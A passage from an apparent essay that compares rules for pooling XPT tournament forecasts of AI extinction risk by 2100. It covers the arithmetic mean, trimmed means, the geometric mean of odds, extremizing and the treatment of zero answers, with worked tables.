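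One explanation is that the groups disagree about when AI will become dangerous, as well as whether it will. FRI's later project with 22 participants is consistent with this. The concerned side's figure for 2100 was 250 times the sceptics', but over the next thousand years the two sides gave 40% and 30% for a broader set of bad outcomes, which included extinction and the loss of at least half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. The broader definition must account for some of the convergence. Still, the two sides gave probabilities of 88% and 90% that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, so the sceptics' low figures for this century did not come from doubt that such systems would exist.

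## The case for the arithmetic mean

The median of the AI experts' answers is the same however high the 14 highest answers are. Anyone who suspects that one of those 14 could be right has a reason to want a rule that takes their values into account, as the arithmetic mean does. Defenders of the mean base their arguments on probability theory and on the way people make decisions.

### Not knowing whom to trust

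In *Average probabilities, not log odds*, Alex Mennen imagines someone who knows nothing about a subject and has to settle on one probability after hearing one expert say 1% and another say 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. Mennen prefers 5.5% and notes that averaging is exactly right when one expert has made good use of all the available information, the other's forecast adds nothing to it, and nobody can tell which expert is which.

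In that situation the answer follows from the law of total probability:

P(extinction) = P(forecaster 1 is right) × p₁ + … + P(forecaster *n* is right) × pₙ

If every forecaster has the same chance of being right, 1/*n*, the right-hand side is the arithmetic mean.

Suppose a coin flip selects one of two urns, each holding 1,000 balls. The first urn has 300 red balls and the second has one. The chance of drawing a red ball is 15.05%, the arithmetic mean of the two urns' probabilities, and someone who repeats the whole procedure a thousand times will see about 150 red balls. The geometric mean of the two urns' odds corresponds to a probability of only 2%, and a bookmaker who priced bets on red at that probability would quickly lose money.

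The argument is valid, and the dispute is over whether disagreement among forecasters resembles not knowing which urn one has. Mennen grants that it sometimes doesn't. Suppose a claim starts at 50%, and two experts separately find evidence that lowers their own estimates to 25%. Each has found evidence of three to one against the claim, which combines to nine to one. The right answer is therefore 10%, lower than either expert's estimate. If the claim had started at 10%, the same two estimates of 25% would combine to 50%. Any kind of average would give 25% in both cases.

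The assumption of independent evidence fits the XPT poorly, because participants spent months reading the same arguments in the same teams. The assumption that each forecaster is equally likely to be right is not an obvious fit either. A superforecaster who answers 0.1% after hearing those arguments can give a colleague's 30% at most a 1-in-300 chance of being correct, because a 1-in-300 chance of a 30% risk already comes to 0.1%. Averaging overrules that confidence by giving both forecasts equal weight. I think people who like the mean and people who don't disagree mainly about whether it should, which the formula can't settle.

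### Decisions with a lot at stake

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, tends to favour the arithmetic mean when the probability will be used to calculate expected value. In one of his examples, a safe option is worth 10, and a gamble is worth 500 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Two experts put the chance of success at 10% and 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 using the arithmetic mean (5.05%) but about 5 using the geometric mean of odds (about 1%), so one should take it under the first rule but not the second.

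If the second expert instead says one in a billion, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds drops to about one in 100,000. The gamble then looks worse than the safe option even if the prize is a thousand times larger. Ord finds this absurd because one of the two experts still thinks there is a 10% chance of winning.

Suppose that nine people put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.001%, a tenth puts it at 30%, and a precaution is worth taking if the risk is above 1%. The mean is 3%, which is high enough to justify the precaution. The median is 0.001% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.003%, both too low to justify it.

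Mennen makes a related point about scale. If one expert's answer rises from 1% to 3%, the expected loss rises by the equivalent of two percentage points. If another's falls from 0.01% to 0.0000001%, the expected loss falls by the equivalent of only about 0.01 percentage points. In log-odds, however, the second change is about ten times as large as the first, so it has more effect on the geometric mean of odds even though it matters much less to the decision.

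The argument also applies to choosing between the two groups. Someone who gives the AI experts as a group only a one-in-ten chance of being right, and takes their mean to be roughly 12.5%, gets a risk of at least 1.25%, even treating the superforecasters' estimate as zero. That is more than three times the superforecasters' median.

High stakes alone don't make an event more likely. Calculating the expected loss already involves multiplying the size of the loss by its probability, so raising the probability because the loss is large would count its size twice. Someone who has another reason to think the best pooled figure is 0.003% should use it and accept the result. The argument from stakes shows how much harm the wrong pooling rule could do, but it depends on the argument from total probability to establish which rule is right.

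Averaging over experts can also favour the optimists. Suppose two experts put the yearly chance that an institution fails at 10% and 0.1%. If each is equally likely to be right, its expected lifespan is the average of 10 years and 1,000 years, or 505 years. A constant yearly risk of about 0.2% would give the same lifespan. That is far below the arithmetic mean of the two risks, 5.05%, and also below the geometric mean of odds. On this reasoning, one should average the quantity that matters for the decision. For extinction by 2100 that quantity is the probability itself, so the arithmetic mean would be the right rule.

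The same logic applies to Grilo's annual figures. Each year without extinction is some evidence that the less worried forecasters were right, so the group's implied yearly risk should fall over time. One should therefore average the forecasters' probabilities for the full 78 years, which gives 4% to 8%, rather than project the mean annual risk forward unchanged, which gives 8.9%.

### Adding up separate causes

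If only one cause can be responsible for extinction, the probability of extinction from any cause should equal the sum of the probabilities for each cause. The arithmetic mean preserves this equality because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The example below uses two forecasters whose own probabilities add up.

| | AI | Other causes | Sum of the two | Total, pooled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
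| Forecaster A | 0.1% | 1% | 1.1% | |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% | |
| Arithmetic mean | 5.05% | 0.55% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.04% | 0.32% | 1.36% | 3.4% |

Pooling the two forecasters' estimates by the geometric mean of odds gives a total risk two and a half times the sum of the component risks, although neither forecaster's own estimates have this discrepancy.

One can repair this by pooling all three outcomes together (AI, other causes, survival) and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. That gives 1.05% for AI and 0.33% for other causes. But the total risk of extinction is then 1.4%, while a single question about extinction gave 3.4%, and the only difference is that the question was split; the forecasters' beliefs are the same.

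Mennen's example has three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome 32.5%, so the three add up to only about 97%. A reader proposed rescaling them to a third each. Mennen replied that the first outcome would then get 32.5% if asked about alone but 33.3% if the others were also included, and that the change would always be upward. A sensible forecaster shouldn't be able to predict whether asking another question will raise or lower the forecast.

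This problem matters to anyone comparing AI with other risks or dividing a budget among them, though not to someone who only wants a number for AI. The tournament's answers show how large it is. The table adds up Grilo's annual risk figures for all participants, excluding answers of exactly zero.

| Annual risk | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, published | 0.120% | 0.0129% | 0.00548% |
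| Nuclear weapons, published | 0.0208% | 0.00128% | 0.00094% |
| Non-anthropogenic causes other than pathogens, published | 0.0084% | 0.00006% | 0.00005% |
| Sum, calculated | 0.149% | 0.0142% | 0.0065% |
| Any cause, published | 0.165% | 0.0287% | 0.0136% |
| Sum as a share of any cause, calculated | 90% | 50% | 48% |

The listed causes make up 90% of the total under arithmetic means and about half under the other two rules. The list omits pathogens and anything else FRI didn't ask about in the main tournament. With arithmetic means, one can read the missing tenth as roughly what participants on average expected from those other causes. With the other rules, the missing half mixes real risks with an artefact of the pooling, and the totals alone aren't enough to separate the two.

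The check is approximate because annualising distorts the means a little and slightly different groups answered each question. Leaving out the zeros hardly matters, since the mean can include them and doing so changes 90% to 89%.

### One answer of 90%

The usual objection to the mean is that a single person can move it too far. One answer of 90% adds 3.1 percentage points to the AI experts' mean and 1.0 point to the superforecasters', which is more than the group's median in each case. If the person who gave that answer was careless, most of the group's forecast comes from a careless answer.

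Defenders of the mean can answer that the worried expert's forecast is information, and that the mean weighs it correctly. If there is one chance in 29 that this expert is right, the forecast should add 3.1 points. As Mennen points out, one person's influence on the mean is also limited, because no answer can exceed 100%. Log-odds have no limit in either direction, so under the geometric rule one unreliable person can move the result as far as they like.

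A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* offered a counterexample to averaging probabilities. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth person says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket well worth buying. Another commenter replied with a case that has the same numbers. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth has looked up the sequence, found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten.

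Suppose that the nine are right about the lottery and the tenth is right about the virus. The errors are then as follows.

| | Arithmetic mean, about 1 in 100 | Geometric mean of odds, about 1 in 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery, true chance 1 in 100 million | too high by a factor of a million | too high by a factor of 5 |
| Virus, true chance 1 in 10 | too low by a factor of 10 | too low by a factor of 2 million |

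The ten numbers are the same in both cases, so we can't choose a pooling rule from them alone. We also need to know something about the forecasters or the subject.

Nobody can look up the right answer for AI extinction, but we can check whether the high forecasts are isolated, and among the AI experts they don't seem to be. If the experts' answers follow the evenly spread pattern used earlier to estimate their mean, the three highest make up just over half of the total, which is a lot of influence for three people. Yet dropping the highest lowers the mean only from 12.5% to about 10%. Bringing it below the published median of 3% would mean dropping the seven highest, nearly a quarter of the group. A typing error can't account for that many high forecasts, and participants had months to correct any they made.

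The objection does better against the superforecasters' mean, especially for 2030, where two high answers out of 88 could account for nearly everything.

The high answers can be inaccurate even though they are sincere. The people with the best reciprocal scores gave lower answers, but that is only weak evidence that the high ones are wrong. Mennen also argues that the person who gives the most extreme number doesn't necessarily have the strongest evidence. Suppose one expert gives every possible sequence of the next 20 coin flips the same chance, about one in a million, and another gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The second expert claims to know something remarkable, while the first gives the tiny number that anyone would give if they knew nothing special about the coin.

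A forecast of one in a million for AI extinction could likewise be a default. But if extinction is that unlikely by default, a forecast of 30% needs a great deal of evidence, and the two groups spent four months arguing about whether the worried experts have it.

People who distrust high answers can keep the total-probability formula and change its weights. If they think an answer of 90% is a tenth as likely to be right as any other expert's, it adds 0.3 percentage points to the experts' mean instead of 3.1. This is more honest than switching rules to get a lower number, although it requires them to state whom they distrust and by how much.

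### Trimmed means

A trimmed mean, which is a compromise between the mean and the median, removes a fixed share of the answers from each end and averages the rest. Removing nothing gives the mean, and removing nearly half from each end gives the median.

*Utilities for Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts* (Hickman and Jacobs, 2023) documents FRI's software for computing trimmed means, which offers three variants, each with a default trim of 10%. The ordinary version cuts the top 10% and the bottom 10% of answers. The highest-density trimmed mean, from Powell and colleagues, averages only the answers in the shortest interval that contains 90% of them. The "softened" mean cuts only from the bottom if the mean is below 50%, and only from the top if it is above. Hickman and Jacobs note that softening goes against the usual advice to push a pooled forecast further from 50%, but that it performs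 well when some of the crowd are overconfident.

Applied to the assumed pattern of the AI experts' answers, and with 10% of 29 rounded to three people, they give the following.

| Rule | Answers removed | AI experts, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | none | 12.5% |
| Trimmed mean | three highest, three lowest | 7.4% |
| Highest-density trimmed mean | three highest | 6.5% |
| Softened mean | three lowest | 13.9% |

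With answers like these, nearly all of the effect of trimming the same number from each end comes from removing the highest ones. The three highest answers add up to more than 190 points, and the three lowest add up to almost nothing.

The highest-density version removes only high answers here, because most answers are close to zero and the shortest interval starts there. Measuring the interval in log-odds would remove the two very low answers first. Which answers are trimmed therefore depends on the choice between probabilities and log-odds.

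None of these alternatives to the mean has a justification like the law of total probability. Trimming the three highest extinction forecasts treats the chance that any of them is right as zero, which the argument for the mean was meant to prevent. Trimming is better understood as a safeguard against bad answers, and how much to trim depends on how many bad answers one expects.

The published figures give only a lower bound for the superforecasters' trimmed mean. Removing nine answers from each end leaves 70, of which at least 35 are 0.38% or higher, so the trimmed mean is at least 0.19%. As an illustration, if the superforecasters' log-odds followed a bell curve around the published median, their trimmed mean would be about 0.6% with a spread of a factor of five and about 1.0% with a factor of ten. The experts' 7.4% would then be about 12 or 7 times as high. On the same assumptions, the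 untrimmed means give ratios of about 10 and 4. Trimming raises the ratio in both cases because it removes the few high answers that had pulled the superforecasters' mean towards the experts'.

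## The case for the geometric mean of odds

The arithmetic mean and the trimmed means give the lowest answers almost no influence. If one forecaster says 10% and a second lowers their forecast from 0.1% to 0.01%, the mean stays at about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. Jaime Sevilla, who recommends this rule as the default for pooling forecasts, argues that the second forecaster may have good evidence for the lower number, in which case the pooled figure should be lower too.

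Statisticians have compared ways of combining experts' opinions for decades. By 1986, there were enough proposals for Genest and Zidek to sort them into a taxonomy in *Combining Probability Distributions*.

### Averaging the strength of evidence

Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in log-odds:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(likelihood ratio)

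Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of an event by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Equal changes in log-odds therefore require equally strong evidence, even when the changes in percentage points differ.

Suppose all forecasters start from the same log-odds and then find different evidence. The average of their final log-odds is the shared starting point plus the average strength of their evidence. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, therefore describes the pooled figure as the probability that a hypothetical expert with evidence of average strength would give. Calculating the pooled figure doesn't require knowing the starting point, because each forecast already includes it.

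Neyman's thesis illustrates the advantage with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives that bed a probability of 0.04% and the other two 49.98% each. A second expert looks under the second bed and does the same. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed, but the arithmetic mean gives that bed only 49.98%. The logarithmic pool gives it about 94.6%, because it treats each expert's very low probability as strong evidence.

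A very low extinction forecast may only be a default, like the probabilities of the coin-flip sequences in Mennen's argument, rather than a conclusion drawn from strong evidence. The geometric mean of odds gives it the same influence in either case.

Pooling rules are also linked to how forecasts are scored. Suppose one expert says 10%, another says 50%, and you will lose points according to the number you report. Under the quadratic score, the penalty is the squared distance from the truth. Under the logarithmic score, it is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability you gave to what happened. The first row of the table gives the average penalty for picking an expert at random and repeating that answer.

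| Report | Quadratic, event happens | Quadratic, it doesn't | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random expert | 0.530 | 0.130 | 1.498 | 0.399 |
| Arithmetic mean, 30% | 0.490 | 0.090 | 1.204 | 0.357 |
| Geometric mean of odds, 25% | 0.563 | 0.063 | 1.386 | 0.288 |

Under the quadratic score, the arithmetic mean reduces the penalty by 0.04 whatever happens, which is the largest reduction any report can guarantee. Under the logarithmic score, the geometric mean of odds gives the largest guaranteed reduction, 0.11. Choosing a pooling rule is therefore similar to choosing a scoring rule. If extinction happens, the quadratic penalty is about 1.00 for a forecast of 0.01% and 0.98 for a forecast of 1%, while the logarithmic penalties are 9.2 and 4.6. Anyone who thinks the 0.01% forecast is a much worse mistake has a reason to use the geometric mean of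 odds, though this doesn't answer the argument that decisions depend on the probability itself.

### Pooling before or after new evidence

Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.1% and 10%, then see news that both agree is five times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not. One can pool their forecasts and then update the result, or let each forecaster update and then pool.

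Multiplying each forecaster's odds by five raises the answers to 0.5% and 35.7%.

| Rule | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Arithmetic mean | 21.0% | 18.1% |

The geometric mean of odds always passes this test. The news adds ln 5, or 1.61, to each person's log-odds, and therefore to their average. Statisticians call the property external Bayesianity, because from the outside the group behaves like a single person who follows Bayes' theorem. With the arithmetic mean, the group's forecast depends on whether someone collected the answers before or after the news.

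Alex Mennen, who defends the arithmetic mean, thinks a rule that gives everyone equal weight shouldn't pass this test, because the news is evidence about the forecasters as well as the event. Compared with someone certain that the event wasn't coming, the forecaster who said 10% thought this news 1.4 times as likely, and the one who said 0.1% thought it only 1.004 times as likely. If the two were equally credible beforehand, the first should now get 58% of the weight and the second 42%. Averaging their updated forecasts with those weights gives 21.0%, the same as averaging the original forecasts and then updating.

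The arithmetic mean is therefore consistent if its weights change with the evidence. The 18.1% comes from ignoring what the news revealed about the forecasters. The geometric mean of odds stays consistent only by keeping the weights fixed, which Mennen sees as throwing information away. I think Mennen's reply largely removes the geometric mean's advantage in principle. In practice, people rarely recalculate the weights, so a rule that is consistent without that step is convenient.

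The property also requires everyone to agree on how strongly the news bears on the event. Many of the XPT's participants probably disagreed about this, given how little they persuaded one another. If one person sees a new AI system as five-to-one evidence and another sees it as no evidence, there is no single agreed update to apply to the pooled figure under either rule.

### Consistency and additivity together

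Additivity across causes requires the pooled figure for AI to depend only on people's forecasts for AI, however one divides up the other outcomes. The arithmetic mean has this property. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, cite a theorem of Aczél and Wagner that only weighted arithmetic means have it and also return the shared answer when everyone agrees.

Every weighted mean with fixed weights fails the test of new evidence, unless all the weight is on one person. If the news favours extinction, updated probabilities plotted against the original ones form a curve that flattens as it rises, so updating the average always gives a higher figure than averaging the updates. The only rules that use only the current forecasts and have both properties are those that copy one forecaster.

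Genest also found that two "intuitively appealing axioms of group rationality" can lead to a pooled opinion that ignores all but one member of the group. Few people would accept that as a way to pool the forecasts of 88 superforecasters.

One way around the problem is to let the weights change with the evidence, as Mennen does, which gives a mean that is both additive and consistent. This requires knowing how likely each person thought the evidence was before it arrived, and a list of extinction probabilities doesn't include that.

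The other is to ask only about extinction and survival. The theorem needs at least three possible outcomes. With only two, neither outcome is subdivided, so the geometric mean of odds meets all these conditions. The conflict returns when someone splits extinction into AI and other causes.

### One very low answer

Toby Ord argues against relying on the geometric mean of odds for decisions, using the example of two surveyors who inspect a house. One says there is a 50% chance that it will collapse tonight, and the other says 0.00000000001%. The geometric mean of their odds is about one in three million. Most people would sleep in a house with that risk, but Ord argues that nobody should sleep in this one.

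A single low answer lowers the pooled odds less in a larger group. In a group of *n* people, dividing one person's odds by *k* divides the pooled odds by the *n*th root of *k*.

| People in the group | Effect of dividing one person's odds by a million |
|---|---|
| 2 | pooled odds fall by a factor of 1,000 |
| 5 | by a factor of 16 |
| 29 | by a factor of 1.6 |
| 88 | by a factor of 1.17 |

A single low answer does much less damage in groups the size of the XPT's than in Ord's house, but several together can still matter a lot. If ten of the 88 superforecasters each lowered their answer by a factor of a million, the pooled odds would fall by a factor of 4.8.

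In principle, the rule is just as sensitive to very high answers as to very low ones. A forecast of 99.9999% would raise the pooled log-odds as much as one of 0.0001% would lower them. In the set of forecasts that Grilo analysed, however, the lowest non-zero answer is 20.7 units of log-odds below the median and the highest is only 7.0 above it, so the lowest moves the result about three times as far.

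One remedy is to clip the answers, for example by raising those below the 5th percentile to the 5th and lowering those above the 95th to the 95th. Clipping limits any one person's influence, but the result then depends on where one clips, much as a trimmed mean depends on how much one trims. Some defenders of the rule would also ignore anyone who gives a probability of zero, arguing that such a person isn't taking the question seriously.

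Sevilla replies to Ord that the right rule depends on what the answers represent. He agrees that the arithmetic mean is correct if the two surveyors used incompatible assumptions and one of them must be right. He prefers the geometric mean of odds when people give their overall view, which already allows for the chance that others are right. A surveyor who had heard a colleague say 50% and made any allowance for the colleague being right would not still say 0.00000000001%.

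The XPT asked for overall views, and its participants had plenty of time to hear the other side. That supports Sevilla's choice, but not everyone's answer seems to allow for the chance that the other side is right. Someone who says one in a million can give the median AI expert's 3% at most a one-in-30,000 chance of being right, and few disputes about the future justify such confidence.

### Extremizing

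Averaging can be too cautious when forecasters have separate evidence, as in Mennen's case of two experts who each say 25%. Neyman gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Two experts each see one flip land heads, so each puts the chance of heads on the next flip at two thirds. The right pooled answer is two thirds if they saw the same flip, but three quarters if they saw different flips, because the group has then seen two heads.

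Forecasters call the correction extremizing. It usually means multiplying the pooled log-odds by a factor *d* greater than 1. The right factor depends on how much the experts' information overlaps. It is 1 if they all have the same information. When *n* experts have independent evidence, one should add the strength of that evidence instead of averaging it, so the right factor is *n*, applied to the distance between the pooled log-odds and the experts' shared starting point.

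Since the overlap is usually unknown, Neyman and Roughgarden looked for a factor that does reasonably well in the worst case. They assume that each additional expert's information is worth less the more one already knows. Someone with all the experts' information could improve on the starting point, and they measure what share of that improvement a pooled estimate is guaranteed to achieve. With seven experts, picking one at random guarantees 14%, averaging guarantees 25%, and averaging and then extremizing guarantees 31%.

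Their assumption can fail, because a second answer is sometimes more informative once you know the first. Suppose three players, A, B and C, are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and A and B are asked privately for the chance that C has the king. If both say 50%, neither of them has it, so C must. But no average of the two answers, extremized or not, gives 100%.

FRI's aggutils package, which Hickman and Jacobs document, includes the extremizing factor from this work:

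d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

The package multiplies the average log-odds by a factor of about 1.72 for 88 people and 1.69 for 29. The factor approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the group grows. FRI didn't publish the average log-odds for the two groups, but the medians can stand in for them.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, published | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
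| Log-odds of the median, calculated | −5.57 | −3.48 | |
| Log-odds after extremizing, calculated | −9.57 | −5.89 | |
| Probability after extremizing, calculated | 0.007% | 0.28% | 40 |

Extremizing greatly lowers both groups' pooled forecasts and multiplies the ratio between them by five. The result doesn't depend much on using medians. If the geometric means of odds were 0.2% and 1.5%, which fits the earlier rough estimates, extremizing would give 0.002% and 0.08%, a ratio of about 36. An extremizing factor of 2, which Neyman says worked well on real forecasts in research by Satopää and colleagues, would turn the two medians into 0.0015% and 0.10%, a ratio of about 66.

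The XPT's answers probably don't need extremizing, which corrects for evidence that other forecasters haven't seen. Much of the participants' information overlapped, and Neyman considers a plain average sensible when the overlap is heavy. Their answers differed by factors of thousands, but this seems to be mainly because they disagreed about what the shared arguments showed.

### Extremizing from 50%

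Neyman and Roughgarden's theorem covers estimates of any numerical quantity, judged by squared error. The method it analyzes pushes the average away from a known starting point, the estimate everyone would have given before seeing any evidence. Hickman and Jacobs's function applies the factor to log-odds, which goes beyond what the theorem proves. It also doesn't let the user set the starting point, so multiplying log-odds by 1.72 pushes every probability away from 50%, where log-odds are zero.

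For an election between two evenly matched candidates, 50% is a natural starting probability. For human extinction by 2100, it means that everyone thought extinction as likely as not before considering any evidence. Every forecast below 50% then counts as evidence against extinction, and extremizing gives that evidence more weight. If the 88 superforecasters had started at 50% and each had found independent evidence, the right extremizing factor would be 88, and their pooled forecast would be about one in 10²¹³.

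Neyman's generalized logarithmic pool allows any starting point. With *L₀* for its log-odds and *L* for the average log-odds of the answers, one calculates

extremized log-odds = L₀ + d × (L − L₀)

These are the results for five starting points, again with the published medians as stand-ins.

| Starting point | Superforecasters, calculated | AI experts, calculated | Gap ratio, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
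| 50% | 0.007% | 0.28% | 40 |
| 10% | 0.034% | 1.3% | 37 |
| 1% | 0.19% | 6.3% | 33 |
| 0.1% | 0.99% | 25% | 25 |
| 0.01% | 5.0% | 62% | 13 |

The same superforecaster answers give a figure anywhere from 0.007% to 5.0%, depending on how they are pooled. Extremizing from a starting point of 1% lowers the superforecasters' figure and raises the experts', because the superforecasters' median is below 1% and the experts' is above it. Extremizing from 0.1% raises both figures.

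People don't agree on a starting probability for extinction from AI. Our species' long survival suggests a very low one, but no earlier generation built machines that might outthink it, and someone who presumes such machines are dangerous would start much higher. Much of the disagreement in the tournament may be about this starting probability.

Extremizing raises the gap ratio in every row of the table if both groups share a starting point, but it can lower the ratio if they don't. Suppose the superforecasters began at 0.1% and moved up to 0.38%, while the AI experts began at 10% and moved down to 3%. Extremizing each group from its own starting point gives 0.99% and 1.3%, a ratio of only 1.3.

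## Answers of zero and near zero

The geometric mean of odds gives the smallest answers a lot of influence, with or without extremizing. Grilo counts seven zeros among the XPT's 163 forecasts of AI extinction by 2100, six of them from superforecasters. The superforecasters' nonzero answers start at about one in 100 billion and span about eleven orders of magnitude.

The difference between answers of one in a billion and one in a million should affect the pooled figure only if the forecasters hold different views, not if both simply mean "negligible".

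### What a zero might mean

A forecaster who literally meant 0% could never change their mind, because odds of zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. Grilo calls these answers unreasonable and supposes that the people who gave them meant "astronomically low".

The zeros on other questions mostly support him. Five of 157 people answered zero for extinction from any cause, nine of 159 for natural causes other than pathogens, and ten of 161 for nuclear weapons. So some of the people who answered zero for nuclear weapons almost certainly gave a positive number for extinction overall, which means they were taking the subject seriously. The zeros for natural causes are also hard to take literally. Jean-Marc Salotti, a French scientist, calculated in 2022 that the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact in the next century is around one in 300 million. That is about 0.0000003%,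 and many people would rather type 0 than a number that long.

Some forecasters may not have been rounding, though. One participant recalled a teammate who said that a disaster on this scale couldn't happen unless God decided to end the world. If that teammate answered 0%, the answer was probably sincere.

Very small positive answers can be sincere too. Grilo himself estimates the risk of nuclear extinction at about six in a trillion per year, or roughly one in two billion over the tournament's 78 years. He gives the estimate to three significant figures, which suggests he meant that specific number and not just "negligible".

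Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a reason to distrust such numbers even when someone has worked them out carefully. An expert who calculates a tiny probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(event) = P(event | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(event | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

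Suppose the risk is one in a billion if an argument is sound and 1% if it is flawed. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, the total risk is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the one-in-a-billion estimate. Ord and colleagues apply this reasoning to risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, but it applies to any forecast that rests on an argument, including forecasts based on the claim that an AI system would have no reason to hunt down remote populations.

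This is a good argument against answering zero, but it doesn't give everyone the same minimum. Nearly all of the one in 100,000 comes from the assumed 1%. A sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million even if the argument fails gets a total of two in a billion.

### Four ways to handle a zero

Anyone who wants a geometric mean of odds has to decide what to do with the zeros.

| Treatment | What a superforecaster's zero counts as | What the treatment assumes |
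|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 0% | The forecaster is certain, and that certainty overrides the other 87 people |
| Drop it, as Grilo does | The pooled figure for everyone else, perhaps 0.2% | The answer carries no information |
| Replace it with the 5th percentile of the non-zero answers, the default in FRI's aggutils | Perhaps one in a million, or less | The forecaster agrees with the group's other strong sceptics |
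| Set a floor | A chosen number, such as one in a quadrillion | "Zero" stands for that number |

If one keeps the zeros, a single one makes the whole group's pooled probability zero, which nobody seems to want.

Dropping the zeros from an average has the same effect as replacing each one with the average of the remaining answers, so it treats the six most sceptical superforecasters as if they held the group's typical view.

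Dropping zeros can also raise the pooled odds when a forecaster becomes more sceptical. If the person who said one in 100 billion changed the answer to zero, the superforecasters' pooled odds would rise by about a quarter. Replacing zeros with the 5th percentile has the same defect. If that percentile is one in a million, the same change would raise the pooled odds by about 14%.

The percentile method, which Hickman and Jacobs document, at least uses a replacement value based on people's answers. Across all 156 non-zero answers, the 5th percentile is just under one in a million. The 5th percentile for superforecasters alone is probably lower, since they gave most of the very low answers. As a side effect, noted in the package's manual, the pooled probabilities of extinction and survival no longer have to add up to 100%.

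A floor of one in a quadrillion is lower than every non-zero answer, so it preserves the order of the forecasts, but it attributes to the six people who answered zero a number that none of them gave. A higher floor, such as one in a million, attributes a less extreme belief to them, but it also requires raising the non-zero answers below one in a million. Otherwise, the people who answered zero would count as less sceptical than some who didn't.

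### Who gave the seventh zero

Grilo's counts show only that the seventh zero didn't come from a superforecaster. It probably didn't come from one of the 15 general experts on existential risk either, because FRI's released data has no extreme outliers among their answers for 2100. It may be one of the two very low answers from AI experts, or it may have come from an expert in another field, such as nuclear weapons.

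The percentile method would replace an AI expert's zero with a much larger number than a superforecaster's zero, because the replacement depends on the other answers in each group. The AI experts gave 28 non-zero answers, so the 5th percentile, as software usually calculates it, lies between the second and third lowest. If only one of the 28 is extremely low, the second and third lowest are both around 0.1%, and the method would replace the expert's zero with about that figure. That would be at least a thousand times larger than the replacement for a superforecaster's zero.

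### How far the floor moves the gap

When *k* of *n* people answered zero, each tenfold cut in the floor multiplies the pooled odds by

10^(−k/n)

With six zeros among 88 superforecasters, each tenfold cut in the floor multiplies their pooled figure by 0.855. Lowering the floor from one in a million to one in a quadrillion takes nine such cuts, which together reduce the figure about fourfold. With one zero among 29 AI experts, the factor is 0.924, so the same nine cuts would roughly halve their figure.

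The gap ratio therefore grows as the floor falls. Lowering the floor from one in a million to one in a quadrillion multiplies the ratio by 4.1 if the seventh zero came from someone in another field, and by 2.0 if it came from an AI expert. These multipliers depend only on each group's size and number of zeros.

The table's percentages depend on the assumption that the non-zero answers pool to 0.2% for the superforecasters and 1.5% for the AI experts, which fits the earlier rough estimates. All figures in it are calculated for illustration.

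| Each zero counts as | Superforecasters | AI experts, if one answered zero | Gap ratio, no AI expert's zero | Gap ratio, one AI expert's zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.20% | 1.5% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| One in a million | 0.12% | 1.1% | 13 | 9.1 |
| One in a billion | 0.074% | 0.85% | 20 | 11 |
| One in a trillion | 0.047% | 0.67% | 32 | 14 |
| One in a quadrillion | 0.029% | 0.53% | 52 | 18 |

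The same forecasts and the same pooling rule can give a gap ratio of 7.5 or 52, depending only on what probability six people's zeros are taken to mean. If nobody can say whether those six meant one in a million or one in a quadrillion, the rule doesn't give a precise gap.

The changes are small in percentage points. The superforecasters' figure falls by less than 0.2 points from the top of the table to the bottom. If no AI expert answered zero, the difference between the groups grows only from 1.3 to about 1.5 points.

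The effect also appears in the pool of all participants, where the starting point is Grilo's published figure rather than an assumption. Without the seven zeros, the geometric mean of odds gives about 0.45% over 78 years. Counting the zeros as one in a million lowers it to about 0.31%, and counting them as one in a quadrillion lowers it to about 0.13%.

The floor doesn't affect the median as long as the floor is below the middle answer, and it barely affects the arithmetic mean. Replacing six zeros with one in a million adds about 0.000007 percentage points to the superforecasters' mean. Leaving the six people out has a larger effect, because the same total is divided by 82 instead of 88, but it still raises the mean by only 7%. The gap ratio of the means would fall by at most about 7%.

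Tiny non-zero answers matter less here than the zeros. About eight of the 156 non-zero answers are below one in a million. If all eight came from superforecasters and were as low as one in 100 billion, raising them to one in a million would multiply that group's pooled odds by 2.9. The real effect must be smaller, because some of the eight were higher than one in 100 billion.

The problem also affects the AI experts' forecasts for earlier dates. Their answers for 2030 span about ten orders of magnitude, so the geometric mean of their odds depends heavily on how literally one takes the smallest answers.

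### Percentages and odds

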